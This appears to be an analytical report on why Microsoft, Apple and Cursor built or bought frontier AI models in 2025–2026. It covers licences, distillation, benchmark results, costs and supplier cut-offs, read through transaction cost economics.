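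The team did not distil from other developers' models. It also left out text generated by language models and tried to remove such text from the material it collected. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model learned to reason without first seeing examples of another model's reasoning. Microsoft argues that distillation is faster but ties a model to its teacher's design choices. It also tells business customers that they can trust a model whose data Microsoft can trace. Microsoft may also have wanted to avoid the October agreement's compute thresholds, which do not apply to a model free of OpenAI's technology, but it does not give this as a motive.

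MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) puts the SWE-Bench Pro score level with that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a blind comparison on 1,276 tasks, professional raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1's answers to those of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper Anthropic model. In Semafor's *Microsoft’s AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played*, Suleyman said Microsoft had caught up with the best models of a few months earlier, which is a fair description of its overall position.

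### MAI-Base-2

*Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI* (Microsoft AI, 2026) announced a much larger base model, MAI-Base-2, on 15 October 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active. *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Microsoft trained it on 16,000 GB200 chips for 38 days in August and September. That is nearly 15 million chip-hours, more than twice what Meta used for Llama 3 70B, and on much faster chips. Microsoft also said the model trained 4 to 12 times as efficiently as DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, which it considered the best open base model.

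On the same day, Suleyman told employees that the new model was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Microsoft had needed only a quarter of the computing power. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：新基础模型超越OpenAI同类产品，算力仅为其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese account of Business Insider's reporting, adds that the comparison used technical information Microsoft holds about OpenAI's models. Suleyman said Microsoft had compared the models privately. Outsiders could not repeat the test, and Suleyman had reason to praise the work of the staff he was addressing.

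OpenAI had just published its models' scores on log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). On 22 November, Suleyman released Microsoft's own score with OpenAI's permission, according to the Chinese news report *微软AI首席执行官苏莱曼：支持OpenAI提高透明度的倡议* (界面新闻, 2026). *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) gives that score as 0.819, compared with about 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for OpenAI's newest models. Suleyman now said Microsoft's model was "in the same ballpark" as the base of GPT-5.6 Sol.

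"In the same ballpark" is a weaker claim than "better". The two statements may rest on different tests, since the November score comes from OpenAI's own evaluation data, but the November statement is safer to rely on. Even by that statement, Microsoft was close to a model that OpenAI had released only that summer. The claim about a quarter of the compute has no comparable public support.

A base model still needs post-training before most customers can use it, and a good base does not guarantee a good product. Microsoft announced seven more models on 17 November, but they were specialised, and its website still offered MAI-Thinking-1 for difficult reasoning. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that MAI Code 2 has 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price.

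### Where Microsoft stopped buying, and where it did not

Microsoft first replaced bought models with its own in narrow, frequent tasks. For Excel, the company further trained MAI-Code-1-Flash, a small coding model, by reinforcement learning in a simulated spreadsheet environment. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) reports that, judging by user feedback, the resulting model was on par with GPT-5.6 for the most common Excel tasks. The smaller model also runs on older Nvidia chips, which lowers its cost. In GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, programmers accepted about 10% more of MAI-Code-1-Flash's suggestions than of those from small OpenAI and Anthropic models.

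Microsoft chose these comparisons itself, and "the most common tasks" leaves out the difficult ones, where customers may most need a stronger model. But the models were doing real work for paying customers, which is better evidence of substitution than a benchmark score.

*Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most Copilot requests. Microsoft switched to its own models where they were cheaper or where customers needed their data to stay in a particular place. Those models handled very little traffic for an office suite of that size. They were answering tens of thousands of prompts a week in programs such as Excel and Outlook, according to the Chinese technology report *全球办公AI王座易主！GPT-5.6接管微软全家桶，数亿打工人集体换脑* (新智元, 2026).

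According to the same report, Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version built into Word, Excel and PowerPoint, got GPT-5.6 as its preferred model in an announcement about two days after Bloomberg's story. Microsoft would also pay for some of its use of the model through OpenAI's API, even though it already had a licence to it. The report does not explain these API purchases, but a shortage of chips at Microsoft is one possibility.

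Microsoft began paying Anthropic for a different reason, which was to improve Copilot. In the summer of 2025, customers were complaining that Copilot was bad at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint, and Charles Lamanna, then a Microsoft president, proposed buying Anthropic's models. "At the time, that was heresy," he recalled (quoted in Parekh, 2026, *AI: Microsoft’s Copilot evolving to ‘a Costco of AI’*). By October 2026, Copilot was sending each task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft.

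### Four explanations

The removal of the legal bar best explains the timing. MAI-Thinking-1 appeared about seven months after the October agreement and MAI-Base-2 about a year after it. But the change does not explain why Microsoft wanted to build its own models. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn in November 2025 that his division had been working towards self-sufficiency for about a year, which means it had this goal before the agreement removed the bar. The bar also matters less for the small models. MAI-Code-1-Flash has only 5 billion parameters by Suleyman's account, so Microsoft could perhaps have trained it under the old cap.

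Cost is a good explanation for Microsoft's small models. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, called the use of more varied models "a margin improvement opportunity" in July 2026. *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026) also gave cost as the reason for the replacements. Semafor reported that Microsoft had told some employees to stop using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, partly because the tokens were expensive. Microsoft also has enough users to justify the fixed cost of training.

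How much Microsoft saves is less clear than its advertising suggests. In his June speech, published as Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), Suleyman described a model tuned for Excel as comparable to GPT-5.4 and up to ten times more efficient. According to a footnote, the estimate is based on OpenAI's public prices, which Microsoft may not pay because its licence lets it run OpenAI's models on its own computers. When Microsoft replaces an OpenAI model there, the saving probably comes mostly from running a smaller model, whereas replacing an Anthropic model also avoids paying the supplier's margin.

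Cost is a weaker explanation for MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, because Microsoft could have cut the cost of AI in Excel without building a model close to the frontier. Still, a large base model can help train cheaper ones, and a business with revenue of more than $37 billion a year may eventually recover the expense.

In transaction cost economics, the first explanation for Microsoft's decision to build would be fear of hold-up. Suleyman's statement that Microsoft must be "truly self-sufficient in AI", quoted in *Microsoft AI CEO* (Jungco, 2026), gives this some support. The order of events fits less well. The October agreement secured Microsoft's licence beyond AGI, the April revision removed the AGI clause, and Anthropic had become an alternative supplier. In the inequality from the first section, these changes lower both q, the risk of losing supply, and L, the loss if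 it happens. They should have made building less attractive, but Microsoft built more.

Suleyman also did not seem to expect a sudden cut-off. The Executive Brief's *Mustafa Suleyman says Microsoft was “set free” from OpenAI six months ago*, a summary of an interview, reports that he saw no urgent need to fill gaps within three or six months, since Microsoft had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and many others. The Stack's *Microsoft’s new models give it a better moat* noted that OpenAI, in turn, relied on Microsoft's database software for ChatGPT's memory and might struggle to replace it.

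The hold-up argument is still plausible over a longer period. Microsoft's licence ends in 2032, and Suleyman expected the company to need several years to reach the frontier. If Microsoft waited until 2031 to start, it would have to negotiate the next contract without a frontier model of its own. I expect a cautious buyer would start early, but so would a company that only wanted lower costs, so this version of the argument is difficult to test.

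The remaining explanation is bargaining power, which matters even if the customer doesn't fear being cut off. Suppose a supplier's model is worth $100 million a year to a customer whose best alternative is worth $40 million. The supplier adds $60 million, and if the two split this equally, the customer pays $30 million. If the customer then builds a model worth $80 million, the supplier adds only $20 million, and the same split lowers the payment to $10 million. The in-house model saves the customer $20 million a year even if it is never used. These numbers are invented, and the saving has to cover the cost of building the model. But the example shows why a company might make and buy the same thing at once, which economists call tapered integration.

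This fits Microsoft's habit of advertising its own models while using other companies' models for most Copilot work. Ehsan argued the same in October, writing that MAI-Base-2 limits OpenAI's bargaining power while Microsoft keeps earning Azure revenue from OpenAI. The incentive is somewhat weaker than in the example because Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, so each dollar of profit it bargained away from OpenAI would cost it about 27 cents as a shareholder. There is also no direct evidence that Microsoft got a better price. The companies agreed to both revisions before MAI-Thinking-1 came out, so at most those terms reflect what OpenAI expected Microsoft to build.

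Coordination may also matter, as some historians believe it did for General Motors and Fisher Body. Suleyman told Semafor that a model must be "tuned to the harness", meaning the software that connects it to tools and files. Microsoft owns Excel and can watch how people use it, so its researchers can train a model inside the product without giving that knowledge to a supplier that also sells to competitors.

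Cost and coordination explain Microsoft's small models, which replaced purchased models in ordinary tasks. Its frontier-sized model makes more sense as bargaining power and as insurance for the years after 2032, and Microsoft could pursue it freely only once the contract changed. Asset specificity, the cause the theory emphasises most, has little support here, because a company that can send each task to any of three suppliers is not closely tied to one of them, at least for those tasks.

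### How independent Microsoft is

Microsoft appears to pass the test of independence. It trains base models on a cluster it operates, using its own collection of data and no outputs from other models. If OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped supplying it, Copilot would get worse, but Microsoft could begin another training run. MAI-Thinking-1 does use OpenAI's tokenizer, the fixed list of about 200,000 word fragments into which the model divides text. Microsoft chose it to fit existing software, but could replace it, having reported some improvement from its own tokenizers.

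The licence is a more serious complication, because Microsoft can benefit from OpenAI's work through it without using distillation. The October agreement gave Microsoft rights to the architecture and weights of OpenAI's models and, for a shorter period, to the confidential methods behind them. Researchers who can study a competitor's finished model learn which designs work at large scale and avoid some expensive failures. They also know what score to beat, as Suleyman's private comparison showed.

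Outsiders can't judge how much Microsoft has benefited from OpenAI's secrets. The technical report on MAI-Thinking-1 credits published research for many of the model's design choices, including Google's research for the pattern of attention layers, and describes the experiments behind others. It gives no sign that the model needed OpenAI's secrets. MAI-Base-2 is closer to the frontier, where unpublished methods probably matter more.

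After a cut-off, Microsoft's researchers would keep what they already know but could no longer learn how OpenAI's next models work. Microsoft would probably still be able to train models as good as its current ones, which is all the test requires, but find it harder to keep pace. A count of independent developers can therefore include Microsoft once its released models are close enough to the best, even though it owns about a quarter of OpenAI, which is also on the list.

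## Apple: buying from Google after trying to build

Apple tried to build its own models before turning to Google, whereas Microsoft began to build after years of buying. By 2023 Apple had an internal chatbot known as Apple GPT, and in 2024 it introduced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features powered by its own models. In January 2026 it agreed to base the next generation of those models on Gemini, Google's family of frontier models.

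Apple normally prefers to make the technology it depends on. *Google wins big in AI deal with Apple* (Kahn and Nolan, 2026) calls the company "a champion of vertical integration" and notes that it has often learned a key technology from a partner before bringing the work in-house, as it did with chips. Apple could also afford to build its own AI models. Google alone pays it about $20 billion a year to be the default search engine on iPhones, according to *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

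### Confirmed and reported terms

Apple and Google have confirmed little about their deal. In a joint statement on 12 January (Google, 2026), they announced a multi-year collaboration in which Apple's next models would be based on Gemini and Google's cloud technology. They said Apple had decided after an evaluation that Google offered "the most capable foundation". Apple Intelligence would still run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, a server system that Apple designed to process requests without storing users' data. The statement gave no price, end date or model size.

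Journalists reported the other terms, citing unnamed sources. Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year* (2025) put the price at about $1 billion a year for a Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters. Apple's existing model had 150 billion, according to Android Authority. The DeepLearning.AI article cites a Financial Times report that the companies structured the deal as a cloud-computing contract, not a licence. It also cites reports that the first custom model would run on Apple's servers and that a stronger successor might run on Google's. Kahn and Nolan add that the deal is not exclusive, so Apple can keep buying from OpenAI.

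The most unusual reported term lets Apple use Gemini to produce smaller models, a process called distillation. The Information's *Apple Can 'Distill' Google's Big Gemini Model* (March 2026) attributes this to a person with direct knowledge, who also said that Apple has complete access to Gemini in its own data centres. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026) reports that Apple can train these models on Gemini's reasoning as well as its answers.

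A customer with API access sees only the text a model returns, while a company with full access can also record the calculations that produced it. The Information's article, quoted in MacTech (2026), says that imitating these calculations may be more effective than imitating the answers alone. The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access* points out that Apple is paying for something Chinese companies allegedly do in secret.

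A licence to distil gives Apple some of the control that ownership would, because Apple holds the weights of the smaller models. Neither company has said whether Apple may keep using these models after the contract ends, so it is uncertain how long this control will last.

### What Apple released

Apple previewed the new models in June 2026 and released them to the public with iOS 27 on 14 September. They power Siri AI, a rebuilt voice assistant that can search a user's messages and photos and carry out tasks across apps. Apple describes five models on its research site. The last column of the table comes from a press briefing reported in MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026).

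| Model | Parameters | Where it runs | Gemini's role, by Apple's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion | On the device | Apple refined the model on Gemini's outputs |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion, with 1–4 billion active | On the device | Same |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Unpublished | Servers with Apple's chips | Same |
| ADM 3 Cloud (images) | Unpublished | Servers with Apple's chips | Same |
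| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Unpublished | Nvidia chips in Google's cloud | Quality "similar to Gemini frontier models"; method unstated |

Apple has described the models' origin in several ways. In January it said they would be based on Gemini. Apple's June press release, *WWDC26* (2026), does not mention Google, while its research site describes the models as "custom-built in collaboration with Google". At the briefing, Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, said Apple had trained four of them on proprietary data and refined them with Gemini's outputs. Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software engineering, said Apple used none of the models that Google deploys to its own customers. His statement does not rule out that Apple used a version Google made specially for it.

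According to the research site, all five models share "a common initial foundation", and Apple greatly expanded its pre-training on TPUs, the AI chips Google designs. Apple does not say whether this foundation began with Gemini's weights. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, another DeepLearning.AI article, describes all five models, including Cloud Pro, as distilled from Gemini.

Outsiders can check very little of this. Simon (2026), in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, tested Core Advanced on a Mac without opening its files and found that its tokenizer has the same 262,144-entry vocabulary as Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google. This is evidence of Google's involvement, but it doesn't show where the weights came from, since Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 from scratch using OpenAI's tokenizer. Apple probably did much of the training of the four smaller models itself, with Gemini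 as their teacher. The public evidence doesn't show who did what for Cloud Pro.

### Why the theory might predict buying

By July 2025 Apple was evaluating models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic's would have cost $1.5 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg report cited in APH Networks' *Apple to Reportedly Pay Google $1 Billion a Year*, so Google's price was a third lower. OpenAI reportedly made a "conscious decision" not to supply Apple with custom models because it was developing its own devices. That still left two willing suppliers, so Apple could use one's offer to negotiate with the other.

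Apple also kept the parts of the product most specific to it. Software called the System Orchestrator decides which model handles each request, based on the request's difficulty and how much personal information it needs. The orchestrator draws on an index of the user's content and a list of actions that apps can perform. For current events, Siri relies on a knowledge service that Apple has spent several years building. Google cannot withdraw any of these. In Grossman and Hart's terms, Apple keeps the residual rights over the assets in which its own staff invest most, and Google keeps its incentive to improve Gemini.

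The search agreement protects Apple in a different way. If Google suddenly withdrew Gemini, Apple could make another company's search engine the default on the roughly 1.5 billion iPhones in use. But Apple would lose Google's payments, which are about twenty times what it reportedly pays for Gemini. Because retaliation would be so expensive for both companies, the threat probably deters a sudden cut-off better than it deters a small price rise or a delay in supplying the newest model.

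Low contracting risk may not be why Apple bought, however. Apple announced an improved Siri in June 2024 and said a year later that it had delayed the release because the system did not meet its standards. Some customers sued over advertised features that were missing from their new iPhones. Transaction cost economics is less useful for explaining the choices of a company that tried to make something and failed. LexisNexis' *Apple to use Google’s AI model to run new Siri* cites Bloomberg's report that Gemini was a stopgap until Apple's own systems were ready. If that is right, Apple's lack of a good enough model explains the purchase better than the theory does. The theory still helps explain why Apple could accept depending on Google in the meantime.

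Stopgaps can become permanent. Kahn and Nolan note that Apple never developed its own search engine and that this has not hurt its growth.

### What would make the choice risky later

Olson (2026) argues in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google* that Apple risks relying too much on a competitor and giving it leverage. Google's Android is the main alternative to the iPhone's software, so Google could gain by giving its best models to Android phones first. Google has less reason to do this while Apple can threaten to move to Anthropic and while the search agreement benefits both companies.

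These protections could weaken before the contract comes up for renewal. Anthropic might decide to make devices, as OpenAI did, or a court or regulator might stop Google's search payments. Apple's best researchers might also leave because Google was doing the most interesting work. Apple would then find it harder to build a replacement, and Google would know this when it set the next price. Apple's position would resemble that of the buyer in Williamson's case, who starts with a dozen bidders and ends up with one.

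### Integration against the freedom to switch

Apple could avoid this dependence by using only its own models, but it would then give up the chance to switch to a better supplier. Xu and colleagues use a two-period model to compare these effects when an AI developer and its customer become one firm.

The customer earns θ for each unit of use and pays the developer a fee w. It chooses an amount of effort, Q, to spend on adapting the AI model, and the product's use rises in proportion. Adaptation costs cQ²/(1 + η), where η measures how much the developer's openness about its technology reduces the work. The customer's most profitable choice is

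Q = (1 + η)(θ − w)/2c

so a higher fee leads to less adaptation. A merged firm pays itself no fee, sets w to zero and adapts more.

In the second period, a rival offers another AI model. If the customer stays with the first developer, its experience divides the cost of adaptation by 1 + kQ₁, where Q₁ is its first-period effort and k is the strength of learning. If the customer switches, the information the first developer published divides the cost by 1 + η instead. A merged firm cannot switch in the main version of the model, so it gives up this saving even when η is larger than kQ₁.

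Suppose that a separate customer would switch. It pays a high fee, w_H, in the first period and the rival's low fee, w_L, in the second. Xu and colleagues' equations then imply that a merger raises the two firms' joint profit when

w_H² + θ²(1 + kQ₁) > (1 + η)(θ − w_L)²

Here Q₁ is the merged firm's effort, and η is at its maximum. The term w_H² is the gain from removing the fee in the first period. The rest of the left-hand side is the second-period profit from a familiar AI model, and the right-hand side is the profit from switching.

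One of the paper's examples uses θ = 5, c = 1, w_H = 2.5, w_L = 0.5 and η = 1.5. With these values, the merged firm's Q₁ is 6.25, and the merger is profitable when k is above about 0.124. At that threshold, experience cuts the cost of adapting the familiar model by about 44%, while published information cuts the cost of adapting the rival's by 60%. The merger still breaks even because the merged firm pays no fees. Users benefit from the merger only when k is above about 0.17. Below that, they would be better off if the customer could switch.

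Apple's reported terms remove much of the case for integration. If Apple pays a flat $1 billion a year, the fee does not rise with its use of Gemini and so does not discourage adaptation. With w_H and w_L both at zero, the condition becomes kQ₁ > η. That holds only when a separate customer would stay with its supplier anyway, so a merger gains nothing. A flat fee therefore gives Apple the main benefit of integration while leaving it free to switch suppliers. This argument is weaker for Cloud Pro, because Apple may pay Google according to how much computing that model uses.

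Xu and colleagues also assume that the competing AI models are equally capable and leave out the cost of creating one. Both assumptions make integration look better than it was for Apple, which would have had to pay for a frontier training run and might still have ended up with a weaker model. In Apple's own tests, human graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud on 64.7% of text prompts and its 2025 predecessor on 8.7%. Some of that improvement came from Apple's own work, but the gap suggests that Apple's model would have been considerably worse without Google.

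In an extension of the paper, the merged firm can use the rival's AI model for some of its work. This never leaves society worse off than a complete ban on switching would, and it is closer to how Microsoft runs Copilot.

### How cheap switching has become

Siri AI and Copilot both send different requests to different models. This makes it easy to send a single request to another model, provided that the company has already connected and tested the alternative. But Apple's orchestrator chooses mainly among five models that Apple developed with Google, so it does little to reduce Apple's dependence on Google. ChatGPT is a more independent alternative, but it has a much narrower role because Apple planned to keep it as an option for questions that its own models cannot answer.

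Replacing the models themselves takes longer. Apple would have to distil new ones from another teacher model, compress them to fit its phones and test every feature again. Simon found that Apple's software catalogue lists small helper models for 135 uses. He assumes that Apple retrains an adapter, a small set of additional weights, for each feature whenever it updates the operating system. If so, Apple already repeats much of this work every year, and changing supplier during an update would add less work than the number of features suggests.

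Apple released Siri AI eight months after announcing the agreement with Google and about fourteen months after it was known to be comparing suppliers, which gives a rough idea of the delay. A simple replacement would take less time, since Apple was also rebuilding Siri. Still, even a customer with a great deal of money can need most of a year to put a new supplier's technology into its main product. In the experiments on prompts, tuning for one model carried over only partly to others, which suggests that customers lose some work whenever they switch. In Xu and colleagues' terms, k is probably low for Apple's orchestrator and app connections, which would work with another company's model, and higher for models that Apple has distilled from Gemini.

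### Whether Apple counts

Apple still trains models, but only one of the five, Cloud Pro, might be near the frontier in general ability. The other four are too small or too specialised. Subramanya compared Cloud Pro's quality with that of Google's best models, but the results on Apple's research site compare it only with AFM 3 Cloud. Cloud Pro improved graders' overall satisfaction by about 10% over that model. Without scores on general tests that other developers also use, nobody outside Apple can say how many months Cloud Pro trails the leaders.

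Apple would probably fail the test of independence even if Cloud Pro were at the frontier. If Google ended the agreement, Apple would keep its researchers, its data and perhaps its current weights, but it would lose the teacher model for its next models. Anthropic could replace Google only if it also let Apple distil its models, which is a much larger concession than selling API access. Apple could instead use a strong open-weight model as the teacher, but it would depend on that model's developer to keep releasing new weights.

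Before the agreement, Apple was in roughly the same position as the makers of Olmo. It could train models without help, but they were well behind the best. The agreement gave Apple better models but made it dependent on Google, so a count of independent frontier developers at the end of 2026 should exclude it. Apple would belong in the count if it released a model close to the frontier that it had trained without Gemini's weights or outputs.

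## Cursor: a customer that began to build and lost a supplier

Cursor is an AI code editor, a program in which developers write software with a model's help. Its maker, the startup Anysphere, is usually called Cursor too. The company had far less money than Microsoft or Apple, and it began by buying all its models from other companies and selling access to them. By March 2026 it had turned an open-weight model into a coding model that came close to the ones it was buying. In August, Elon Musk's SpaceX bought the company, and two weeks later OpenAI said it would stop supplying Cursor. OpenAI let its deadline pass without cutting Cursor off and announced a new agreement on 2 December.

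### Selling competitors' models

Cursor subscriptions start at $20 a month, but its suppliers charge by the token, so a heavy user could cost the company more than the subscription brought in. From 2025 two of its suppliers, Anthropic and OpenAI, also competed with it through their coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, so each could influence Cursor's costs while trying to win its customers.

Anthropic had already shown how quickly such a supplier could leave. In June 2025, with less than five days' notice, it cut off most of the direct access that Windsurf, another AI code editor, had to its Claude models. News outlets had reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for customers it expected to keep for a long time.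 OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, the startup Cognition bought what remained of Windsurf, and Anthropic resumed supply.

Windsurf had competed with Claude Code for months without losing access to Anthropic's models. Anthropic cut that access when a rival laboratory seemed likely to buy Windsurf, before a sale was complete. A company in Cursor's position could conclude that its supply depended partly on who owned the company.

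### How Cursor made Composer 2

Cursor had trained two earlier Composer models before it released Composer 2 in March 2026. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026), the team first compared base models on their programming knowledge, their ability to keep track of changing information, and how well they predicted the code in Cursor's own codebase. It also considered how efficiently each would run, and chose Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

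The next stage was continued pretraining, mostly on code. The team did most of this on passages of 32,000 tokens, then used passages of up to 256,000 so that the model could work with large codebases, and finished with a short round of training on specific coding tasks.

To test whether this stage helped, the researchers gave three copies of a smaller model, from the Chinese Qwen family, different amounts of continued pretraining, then the same reinforcement learning. The better a copy predicted code before reinforcement learning, the more reward it earned afterwards. Three copies of one small model are thin evidence, but the result suggests that Cursor would have lost some performance by going straight to reinforcement learning.

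During reinforcement learning, the model attempted each coding task several times, and training made the actions in the better attempts more likely. Each attempt took place in a virtual machine that imitated a real Cursor session, with the same kinds of tools and a duplicate of the servers behind the product. Cursor's clusters could each manage hundreds of thousands of these machines. The researchers also rewarded good coding style and clear communication, and penalised habits that would annoy users, such as creating a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. They added rewards as new problems appeared, such as when the model began writing long passages of reasoning in its code comments.

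Cursor also trained the model to work quickly on easy requests and take longer over hard ones. It subtracted a penalty from the reward according to the formula

C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of the tokens, tool calls and turns the model used, and k and q set the shape of the curve. If k is 1 and q is 0.5, for example, the first 3 units of effort add 2 points to the penalty, the next 5 add another 2, and so do the next 7. An unnecessary step is therefore penalized more heavily in a short task than in a long one. A customer with API access can ask for brief answers or choose a lower effort setting, but the supplier decides in training how the model balances speed against thoroughness. By training its own copy of the weights, Cursor gained what Grossman and Hart would call a residual right of control.

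The training may also have made Cursor less dependent on Moonshot's work than a shared base model suggests. Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more consistent at tasks it could already solve occasionally. If so, it should raise the model's average score but not its best score out of several attempts. Both scores rose throughout Composer 2's training. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, a summary on Cursor's website, Rush takes this as a sign that the model learned new ways to solve problems.

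### Results on Cursor's own work

The table compares Composer 2 with the strongest models Cursor was buying from OpenAI and Anthropic and with two open-weight models. Where it gives two scores, the first comes from Cursor's tests and the second from the model's developer. The exception is Opus 4.6's first Terminal-Bench score, which Cursor took from the public leaderboard.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
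|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 / 75.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 / 77.8 | 58.0 / 65.4 |
| GLM-5 (open weights) | 42.7 | 66.9 / 73.3 | 59.6 / 56.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Composer 2's base) | 36.0 | 65.1 / 73.0 | 47.3 / 50.8 |

Cursor built CursorBench from its engineers' own coding sessions. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two common public tests, and the instructions are much shorter and vaguer. These differences make it more realistic. Because the tasks were never public, other developers' models are also unlikely to have been trained on the answers. But Cursor had trained Composer 2 on similar tasks in the same environment, so the test favours its own model.

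How much Cursor improved on Kimi K2.5 depends on the test. Composer 2 scored 25 points higher on CursorBench and 11 to 14 points higher on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Multilingual, it gained nearly 9 points over the score Cursor measured for Kimi K2.5, but less than 1 point over the score Moonshot measured. Most of the improvement was therefore in the work Cursor's customers do in its editor. In transaction cost economics terms, the investment was highly specific, but no supplier could take advantage of that because Cursor owned the result.

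Outsiders could not easily tell that Composer 2 had started as another company's model. Cursor's launch announcement did not mention Kimi. A user found the name in a model identifier that Cursor's software exposed, and Cursor then confirmed it. The technical report, published days after the launch, names the base model. During those few days, anyone who counted developers from their announcements might have put Cursor on the top rung, with companies that train from scratch, instead of one rung lower.

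### Composer 2.5 and the cost of a task

Cursor used the same base for Composer 2.5 but trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. When the model made a mistake, Cursor also gave it written hints, such as a list of better tools to try. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports independent results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. On the company's index of coding agents, Composer 2.5 scored 63 in Cursor's tool. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 scored 65 in Codex, both at very high effort settings. When Artificial Analysis ran those two models in Cursor's tool, they scored lower than Composer 2.5.

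That last result suggests a disadvantage of buying from competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI may tune their models to their own coding tools, so a customer with a different tool gets less out of the same model. But the effort settings may explain part of the difference.

The models differed much more in cost than in quality. Composer 2.5 cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, or $3 and $15 for a faster version. Even the faster version averaged $0.44 per task on the index, compared with $4.14 for Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting.

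These prices give a rough idea of when building pays. Suppose that keeping Composer up to date cost $400 million a year, an invented figure ten times the one in the first section's example. At a saving of $3.70 per task, Cursor would need about 108 million tasks a year, or roughly 300,000 a day, to recover that cost. The true saving could be smaller, because most users do not need the maximum setting and a large customer may get a discount. It could also be larger, because $0.44 is the price Cursor charges, not its own cost. Still, a popular coding tool could plausibly justify its own model on cost alone, even if it had no fear of losing a supplier.

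Cursor reportedly did 85% of the computing behind Composer 2.5, which would leave 15% for Moonshot's base model, Kimi. If so, Cursor used between five and six times as much computing as Moonshot. It could then probably have paid for the computing to train a base model of this size, and probably started from Kimi because it lacked the data, the know-how or the time. A developer's share of the computing is therefore a poor measure of its independence, since Cursor had not shown it could replace the base model. The share may still matter to the separate legal question of who counts as the model's provider.

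### SpaceX buys Cursor

Cursor could have chosen another base, such as GLM-5, also an open-weight model, which scored higher than Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench before any additional training. But Cursor wanted to stop depending on published weights, so it began training models from scratch, which requires a great many chips.

SpaceX had those chips. In February 2026 it had absorbed xAI, Musk's AI company and the developer of the Grok models. Two months later it agreed to let Cursor train on its hardware and obtained the right either to buy Cursor for $60 billion or to pay $10 billion for their work together. This was a hybrid arrangement that SpaceX could turn into full ownership. According to *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026), the companies agreed on the sale in June and released Grok 4.5 together in July. Cursor offered the model on every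 plan.

SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August, paying entirely in shares. *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that SpaceX recorded a price of $42.5 billion in its accounts, plus $23.4 billion in equity awards that depend on employees' future work. More than a third of the total therefore depends on employees staying, which gives SpaceX some protection against the problem of the indispensable manager in Hart's coal mine example.

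SpaceX, which made AI models, bought a business that sold such models to developers, whereas economists studying older industries usually ask why a manufacturer buys its supplier. SpaceX gained a product with many paying users and a team that knew how to train coding models. Cursor gained chips and a model supplier with the same owner, but that owner competed directly with the other companies whose models Cursor sold.

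### OpenAI's notice of 28 August

Two weeks after the sale closed, OpenAI responded with *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. The company said it intended to wind down its contract with Cursor and proposed to shut off access on 12 November, 76 days later, which it described as the maximum notice the contract provided. Cursor could keep offering OpenAI's existing models until then but would not receive future ones, beginning with the forthcoming Astra.

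OpenAI gave notice under a change-of-control clause, which lets one party end a contract when the other gets a new owner. OpenAI said its custom agreement with Cursor gave it only "a limited time window" to use this right. If it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved, it might have lost its simplest way to end the contract. This makes the notice harder to interpret, since even an undecided supplier would have had good reason to give notice and negotiate during the 76 days.

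OpenAI said it had "enormous respect" for the Cursor team, with which it had worked for nearly four years, and did not accuse Cursor of anything. Its complaint was about Musk's other companies. It said that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI's notice links to a Forbes article of 30 April about Musk's admission that xAI had distilled OpenAI's data to train its models, though the notice itself does not use the word "distillation". OpenAI also said that more capable models gave it "a new level of accountability" for how customers used Astra.

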